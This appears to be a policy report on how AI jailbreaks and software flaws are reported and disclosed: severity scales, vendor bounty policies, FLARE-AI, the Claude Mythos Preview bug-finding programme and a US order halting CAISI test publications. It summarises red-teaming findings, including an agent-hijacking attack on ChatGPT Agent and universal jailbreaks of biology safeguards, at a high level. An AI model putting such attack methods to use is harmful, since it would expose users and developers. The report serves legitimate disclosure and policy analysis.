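A published scale would make such disputes easier to judge. Anthropic has drafted one for jailbreaks that help with hacking, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The assessor scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level, for instance if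 no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the bug.

On this scale, a technique can also score zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it means a jailbreak can look less serious partly because its finder isn't allowed to discuss it. The draft covers only hacking, and Anthropic still reviews the submissions.

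### How 264 AI vendors treat reports

The biggest developers may not be typical. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies from nine lists of AI products published by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The team coded these mentions by topic, with two people independently coding a sample of 100 to check that they agreed, and used archived web pages to trace changes over time.

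They classed 17% of the vendors as proactive, 44% as silent and 39% as restrictive. Of the 103 restrictive vendors, only seven explicitly refused reports about AI, and the other 96 had no reporting channel. Silent vendors have a policy that doesn't mention AI, but they may still act on a report. The coding tool Cursor was in this group but had patched prompt injection flaws. Proactive vendors make clear how they treat AI flaws, even if they reject many of them. Google and Meta are therefore among the nine most supportive companies in the study, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise both for excluding jailbreaks.

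The policies that mention specific flaws show what companies are willing to hear about:

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the vendor's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but they show fairly clearly that vendors accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs or threaten the vendors' own intellectual property, and are much less receptive to reports that a model produces output it shouldn't.

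Some of their reasons are good. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI has argued that flaws in a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because the company can't fix them directly. Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker. It holds when a chatbot swears at a user who asked it to, but not when it gives weapons instructions to a user who plans to hurt somebody else.

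Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving the same vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41%, since journalists notice a misinformation scandal more easily than a quiet data leak. The study also relied on published policies, so it can't show how companies handle reports in practice or what they accept through private programmes.

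### Standard reports, legal protection and shared routing

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors, proposed a replacement for this patchwork. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the problem the proposal was meant to solve. Independent researchers lack legal protection and have no good way to get a report to everyone it concerns, so many report nothing or tell only one developer.

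Their first proposal is a standard flaw report that would identify the system, record when the flaw appeared, explain how to reproduce it and list the policies it violates. The researcher should also measure how often any bad outputs occur. This addresses the difficulty that Cattell and colleagues described, because a developer can do more with a report that a method works on 40 of 50 prompts than with one alarming screenshot.

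Longpre and his co-authors also want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and those clauses could be read broadly enough to cover normal safety research. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI already had safe-harbour clauses, compared with 18% of the others. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such a clause may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks if the policy excludes them.

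The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone able to act on it. These could include the model's developer, the companies that build products on it, the sites that host copies and government agencies. The centre would set a delay before publication and handle requests to extend it. CERT/CC does much the same for software. The centre would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

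### FLARE-AI

Longpre and some of the same collaborators have since built part of this system. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail.

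FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system rejects the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise, the answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions come next.

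The reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. A full report names the model and version, describes the flaw and its effects, gives steps to reproduce it, and says whether the reporter plans to publish. Recipients told the designers that they need to know about publication plans to decide what to deal with first, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about them among the systems surveyed. A sample report in the paper describes how someone extracted part of OpenAI's production models. It lists the severity as high and the prevalence as uncommon, and gives notice of publication within 30 days.

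The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and it suggests recipients based on the answers. The reporter chooses who gets the file, or downloads it and sends it herself, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing. The design sends the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases. This is a sensible way to handle an information hazard, provided each recipient keeps its copy secure.

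One place to report a flaw is VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review the report and, if they think it warrants action, put it through their usual disclosure process. This should work well for a flaw in an AI product, but it is less clear what they could do with a pure jailbreak, given the CVE working group's doubts about assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models.

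There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed. The launch post of 1 July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and gave no figures for use. Before the launch, security researchers had tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Their complaints led to improvements such as an "unknown" option, but this kind of test can't show whether companies respond faster. Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research.

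### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed changing the NDAs, which would still bind participants even with a better reporting form. Under their proposal, companies could still forbid participants to publish full prompts and harmful outputs. Participants could describe their work at a high level once the company had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers. Each company would also accept jailbreak reports all year and publish its severity rubric, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals.

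In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse. It would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at once under a limited embargo. After the embargo it would help the finder to publish and pay a bounty from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. (The US government's own clearinghouse is a separate project, concerned with software vulnerabilities.)

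The complaint about NDAs is well founded, at least for biology, but the case for the clearinghouse is less certain. A single organisation holding unfixed jailbreaks for every major model would be an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger for any central store of flaws. If developers pay for the bounties, they could also threaten to withdraw when they dislike a grade.

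A limited embargo also depends on developers being able to fix jailbreaks reasonably quickly. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right about a particular flaw, the clearinghouse would have to either publish a method that still works or extend the embargo indefinitely, which would be much like imposing an NDA.

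The British government has encouraged bounties without settling these disputes. In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The advice drew on UK AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents, according to Professional Security. The agencies advised developers to define the scope clearly, look for weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also warned of the burden of sorting through reports and said that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity,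 how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how public a programme should be.

### What government testers told the companies

Government testers have a separate private channel for reporting flaws. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, have examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards under voluntary agreements. Both companies described some of the results on 12 September 2025.

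According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought other protections made the vulnerabilities useless, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

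UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Its staff had access that ordinary attackers don't have, including to the reasoning of the models that monitor users and to models with some guardrails removed. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, improving enforcement and giving its classifiers extra training. By the end, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings in the process. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who did the same.

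Anthropic gave both agencies early versions of its classifiers. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of the weaknesses the agencies found, but restructured its safeguards because of one universal jailbreak. Google and its critics may therefore both be right about how long fixes take. A company can fix some flaws in a day, particularly when ordinary software bugs are part of the attack, while others require a redesign.

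The public heard about this mainly from the companies being tested. UK AISI welcomed the two posts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and sent readers to them for details. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, did the same. The posts are informative, but outsiders can't tell from them how many findings the companies left out or hadn't yet fixed.

Anthropic's own disclosures undermine the case for the strictest NDAs. The company published an outline of several kinds of attack that government testers had used to beat its safeguards. Participants in its biology bounty may not do the same without permission, even after a flaw is fixed. If Anthropic can safely publish an outline of what the government testers found, it is hard to see why a similar outline would be dangerous if the finder published it.

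Private testing also depends on the developer's continued cooperation. In September 2026, UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still find flaws later, but too late for Anthropic to correct them before launch.

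## Claude Mythos Preview and the software flaws it found

A jailbreak is more dangerous when the model is good at hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They already knew of thousands of serious flaws that nobody had fixed.

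Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their own software before other developers had a similar model. At launch, about 40 organisations that build or manage critical software had access, according to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Anthropic also searched open-source projects for flaws and reported what it found to their maintainers.

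### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, starting with the most promising, and a final copy judged whether each finding was real and important.

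They described three of the resulting bugs at length. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can tell the sender which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could choose a start about two billion positions away from the real data. This made a 32-bit subtraction overflow, so the start counted as both before the gap and after the latest data. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

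OpenBSD had already patched this bug, so Anthropic could explain it, and any competent programmer can check the explanation. The second example was a real 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The third was in software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product because nobody had patched the flaw.

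Anthropic withheld nearly everything else for the same reason, since over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. It admitted that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify" and offered hashes as a partial remedy. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Anyone with the document can repeat the calculation, but reconstructing the document from the hash isn't practical, and changing even one word produces a different hash. Anthropic could therefore publish the hash of a bug report in April and the report itself months later, and outsiders could check that the report hadn't been altered. It promised to release the reports within 90 plus 45 days of telling the affected party.

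The hashes now have their own public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. According to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, an entry at first shows only a hash and a date. The severity appears once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name appears when the disclosure window closes. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly remove its mistakes.

Using a hash is a clever way to deal with an information hazard, but the hash shows only that a document exists, not that the bug in it is real or serious. It also doesn't reliably show when Anthropic found the bug, because the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash.

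To judge whether the bugs were real, outsiders had to rely on reviewers whom Anthropic had hired. In April, contractors checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, covers a larger sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, judged 90.6% of the findings to be real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. The samples aren't strictly comparable, but the model was evidently better at finding bugs than at rating their severity.

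In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, the security expert who worked on the rediscovery study with Herr, called the company's "trust us" approach a big problem and thought something about the data was fishy. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which was probably too dismissive. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model. UK AISI also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, although those test breaking into networks more than reading code.

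Schneier's complaint about secrecy was fair in the spring but is weaker now. By November, maintainers and others had issued 733 identifiers and advisories for Anthropic's findings, including some for flaws in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL. Outsiders can examine the public ones, but still not the thousands of reports that remain private.

### Reports came faster than repairs

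Anthropic normally gave maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if they produced one sooner. If attackers were already using the flaw, the target was seven days. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to labeling reports as AI-found, including a suggested patch where it has one, and trying to agree on a pace before sending a project many findings. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator.

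In April, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been fully patched. The later counts use a fairer denominator, the flaws that maintainers had heard about. The overall figures for May come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the rest come from Anthropic.

| Date | Reported to open-source maintainers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 May 2026, all severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
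| 22 May 2026, high and critical only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 2 November 2026, all severities | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated a much lower figure of 0.8%, or 202 fixes among 26,153 findings. That is a harsh way to count, because it includes candidates that nobody had reported to maintainers, who therefore couldn't fix them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that the model produced, before anyone checked it.

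Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May: the 90 days had barely begun for many reports, some projects fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason can't explain the November figure, because all 1,596 reports made by 22 May were more than five months old by then. Even if all 629 known fixes were for flaws in those reports, 967 would still have no known fix. Some of these were surely false alarms or bugs that a maintainer had decided not to fix, but the backlog is still large.

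Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already flooded with worthless AI-written bug reports. Several told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send its findings more slowly. Anthropic replied that it paces its reports and filters them before sending. In April, Carlini and colleagues described professional reviewers checking every report before it went out. But by 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without that check, which it said it did when maintainers asked for unchecked reports. By November it had sent 3,225 unchecked reports, 63% of its total, and it now described maintainers' requests as only one of the cases in which it skipped the check. Its policy still says that a human has "generally" reviewed each finding.

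Filtering also delays fixes, since maintainers can't fix a flaw while it waits for review. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic blames limited capacity for many of the delays. It has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, which seems overdue.

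Anthropic also failed to keep to its own deadline. In June, VulnCheck noticed that ten findings were still unpublished after 90 days, and that 168 more would pass that mark within a month. On 16 November, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had not published some overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Waiting was probably safer for users than publishing unpatched flaws, but a deadline that the finder regularly ignores puts little pressure on maintainers.

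### Who got the early warning

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos Preview and similar models and were taking precautions, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was invited but couldn't attend, CBS News reported.

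Regulators class every bank on the list as systemically important, as PYMNTS pointed out, so smaller banks were not at the briefing. Convenience may also have influenced the choice. Most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings when the invitations went out, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). A Bloomberg story made the briefing public two days later.

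The smaller banks may not have missed much information. The meeting was reportedly about what the model could do, and Anthropic had published a long technical account of that on the same day, which anyone could read for free. But the smaller banks couldn't get access to the model or a personal warning from two senior officials, which may be what persuades a chief executive to spend money. At least one bank did have access through Glasswing, and used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

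Glasswing partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic changed the rules to let them share findings with industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared that attackers would target known participants. Lawmakers and others had argued that the restriction put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Financial regulators had also privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

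The new rules allowed partners to share but did not require it, and nobody else got access to the model. There is still a decent argument for starting with large firms, because when Mozilla fixes Firefox, every Firefox user benefits. By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in software that billions of people depend on.

Organisations still have to install all those fixes. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and a hospital with two IT staff will struggle with that more than a large bank will. Organisations without access to the model also can't use it to check their own systems, even if other people's repairs protect them. Access widened over the year, first to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security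 teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters story, reports that in October Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into a programme with three tiers of access for security teams.

### Do embargoes still work?

AI threatens embargoes in two ways. Other people with capable models may find the same flaw during the embargo, and attackers may use a model to work out the flaw from the patch.

Three weeks after the Mythos announcement, open-source developers argued about this in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Jeremy Stanley's projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to make the same assumption as Bachmeyer and give up on embargoes for bugs found this way. He also worried that AI companies train on what users type, so a model might learn about a secret bug from one customer and reveal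 it to another.

Greg Dahlman thought the second worry was exaggerated, because the lists allow an embargo of at most 14 days and training a large model takes much longer. His answer to the first worry depended on how the finder got the bug. He argued that a flaw somebody finds by running a small free model on a Mac Mini is practically public already, while one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find may not be. He also said that dropping the embargo doesn't get bugs fixed any faster, because it turns every report into an emergency and maintainers lose time switching between them.

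Dahlman was right about the burden on maintainers, but his distinction between cheap and expensive discoveries gets weaker as models improve. An ordinary criminal gang could have afforded the thousand runs on OpenBSD and lacked only the model. Anthropic predicted in May that other companies would soon have equally capable models.

By November, Anthropic was saying that independent rediscovery had become more common as models improved, but it published no rate to compare with the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found among older bugs. In at least one case, the security company Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, and the company Wiz independently found both that flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two months of work that followed, in which PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while Cloudflare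 and others prepared protections ahead of disclosure. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then used the experience to develop a five-stage plan under which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

The PHP case supports both sides of the argument. Two teams found the same flaws, as Stanley feared, and an attacker who found them wouldn't have told anyone. But announcing the flaws on the first day would have been worse, because the embargo gave defenders time to protect websites that would take a while to update.

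Secrecy helps much less once the patch is out. Natalie Silvanovich works at Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days in other companies' products. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models let attackers work out a bug from its patch so quickly that it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume they need no time at all. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but Carlini and colleagues tested a related skill by asking models to write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. RAND's human experts had needed a median of 22 days to write one.

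### Shorter deadlines

Finders have reacted differently to the same trend. Their policies for flaws in other people's software now look like this:

| Finder | When it publishes | Delay after a patch | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports made in 2026 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports from January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 30 days | 7 days |
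| Google Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | None | 7 days |
| OpenAI, 2025 policy | No fixed deadline, usually with the vendor's consent | None fixed | May publish without consent |

OpenAI's approach is the most generous to vendors. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI keeps reports private by default but reserves the right to publish if a vendor doesn't respond or act diligently. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company said it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which would take longer to fix. Anthropic concluded from the same progress in AI that vendors should have less time, because the bugs won't stay secret for long. OpenAI's reasoning was sensible when rediscovery was rare, but it is harder to defend after the PHP case, in which OpenAI's own partner was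 one of two finders.

A short deadline only helps if the vendor can meet it. In May, high- and critical-severity bugs from Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but this doesn't show that 30 days is enough, because the average can only include patched bugs and most had no patch. If maintainers don't get faster, Anthropic will have to publish working details of many unfixed flaws or keep granting extensions. It already makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

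Vendors raised similar objections with Project Zero. They said publishing unfixed bugs would harm users, and a strict deadline would push them to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones reported by others. Some vendors might also decide the deadline was impossible to meet and stop trying. Silvanovich accepted enough of this to phase in the cuts over more than a year. She still believes embargoes do some good in the short term.

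Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how soon to publish a flaw's details after it is patched. Project Zero used to wait up to 30 days so that users could install the update. Silvanovich dropped that delay because it created "a false sense of secrecy" when attackers could already read the patch. Anthropic has kept a 30-day delay for the same purpose. If Silvanovich is right about attackers, the delay mostly keeps details from defenders who want to test whether they are safe. It may still slow down the least capable attackers, who won't study a patch but will copy a published explanation.

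Project Zero has also tried giving the public much earlier notice. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it has announced which vendor received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, explained that this was for companies that build on other companies' components. A phone maker may not know that a chip supplier has a fix ready, and the phone maker's customers stay exposed until it finds out. With early notice, the phone maker knows to start asking the supplier. Anthropic's ledger omits the project's name until the window closes, so outsiders can use it to hold Anthropic to account, but a phone maker can't act on it.

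Willis said the notices would not help attackers because they contain no technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the scheme. The risk is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and it has probably grown since 2025, because an attacker can now ask a model to find the bug in the named product. How much a notice helps an attacker depends on the product. An entry on Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page from 30 October 2026 gives little more than "Apple" and "Image Frameworks". Project Zero now finds several bugs a week in products where it once found a few a year, so attackers learn little from hearing that Apple's image software has another one. A notice about a small project that had never appeared on the list would be a much better clue.

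## The order that stopped US publication of AI model tests

Without independent tests, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of much of what Mythos Preview could do. Governments test such models, and UK AISI publishes some of its results, including those for American models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, published much less, and in June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing results.

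### What CAISI had published

CAISI probes companies' safeguards and also measures dangerous model abilities such as hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it early access to their models since it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

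Accounts of how much of this work was public differ by a factor of about ten. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) put the number of published evaluations at more than 40. This is almost certainly a mistake. CAISI announced in May that it had *completed* more than 40, as the Miami Herald reported, and most of those never came out. Since taking the name CAISI in June 2025, the centre had published three reports on particular models:

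| Published | Model tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Behind US models in performance, cost and security |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model when it came out |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models |

CAISI had also published at least one test, run with UK AISI before a model's release, when it was the US AI Safety Institute. That makes four published tests, or about a tenth of the total. The true figure may be slightly higher, because NIST's list of CAISI's publications omits the Kimi report and may omit others, though it is very unlikely to omit the other 36.

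All three reports in the table are about Chinese models because the administration directed CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of those models, as CAISI explained when it released the first DeepSeek report. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the US government was already keeping most of its results on American models private before the order to stop publication.

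### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, which houses CAISI, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

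The order also created a voluntary review before release. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government then helps choose those partners. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before *public* release, which could be much later. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the company released a public version with extra guardrails.

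An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials reportedly wanted 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, got the limit cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The final text states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

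The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Nothing in the order forbids CAISI from publishing. Agencies may share the classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to tell the public anything.

### How the halt became known

The public learned of a separate instruction to CAISI on 9 June, when the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. The directive came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained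 that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman's statement to the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda did not explain the halt.

Fear of misuse is a poor reason to stop the kind of report CAISI had been publishing. It does justify withholding working exploits or the exact wording of a jailbreak, but the reports mostly compared scores. They also covered models that anyone could download, so a capable attacker could run the same tests.

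A better reason would be that officials had not yet decided which results the new process would classify, and didn't want CAISI to publish something they would later regret. That would justify pausing publication for a few weeks but not banning it permanently, and the Journal's sources did describe a pause.

### Senator Budd's letter

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. His office released it four days later. Budd (2026) made these points:

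1. Leading AI companies already work with outside groups that measure their models and look for vulnerabilities. Publishing the findings helps other researchers.
2. CAISI is at the centre of the government's efforts to support that research, and AI companies trust its experts.
3. CAISI has shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. Its work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps businesses avoid unsafe products.
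4. The NSA's expertise is critical too, because adversaries could steal American technology or disrupt it with malicious prompts and poisoned training data.
5. The NSA and CAISI should therefore work together, and CAISI should be able to publish "to the extent possible".

Budd's letter is fairly mild. He supported the order's aims and allowed for secrecy where necessary. His most concrete example, the value of exposing DeepSeek's flaws, doesn't fully support his case. It is a reason to publish tests of Chinese models, and the administration could accept it without publishing any tests of American ones.

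Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with researchers, but that may be wrong. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director right after a sentence that covers both sharing results and setting the threshold for a covered model. The phrase more naturally refers to setting the threshold, which would leave it unclear who decides about sharing.

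### Objections to the secret framework

Other critics were more worried about the review scheme itself. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Engadget that early testing made a lot of sense for critical infrastructure, but called the order opaque. Jain had not yet seen the final text. Merve Hickok made a similar complaint in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), but thought few people would object to better cyber defences in isolation.

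Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The legal group Protect Democracy sued to get it. In September the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all redacted, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel on the case, warned that secret criteria for regulating AI invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could have prevented.

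This objection seems stronger than Budd's. Test questions may need to stay secret, but it's hard to see how a hacker would use the rules on who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how a developer can appeal. A company with friends in government, though, might benefit a great deal if nobody else knew those rules.

There were also doubts about whether the agencies could do the job. CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the classified tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme fails if major developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives hackers another target.

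### The case for classified testing

Even so, there is a good case for classified tests. NSA staff presumably know things about foreign hackers, and about weaknesses in real systems, that they can't put in a public test. A test that uses this knowledge should measure the actual danger better. Secret questions also stay useful for longer, because developers can't train their models on them.

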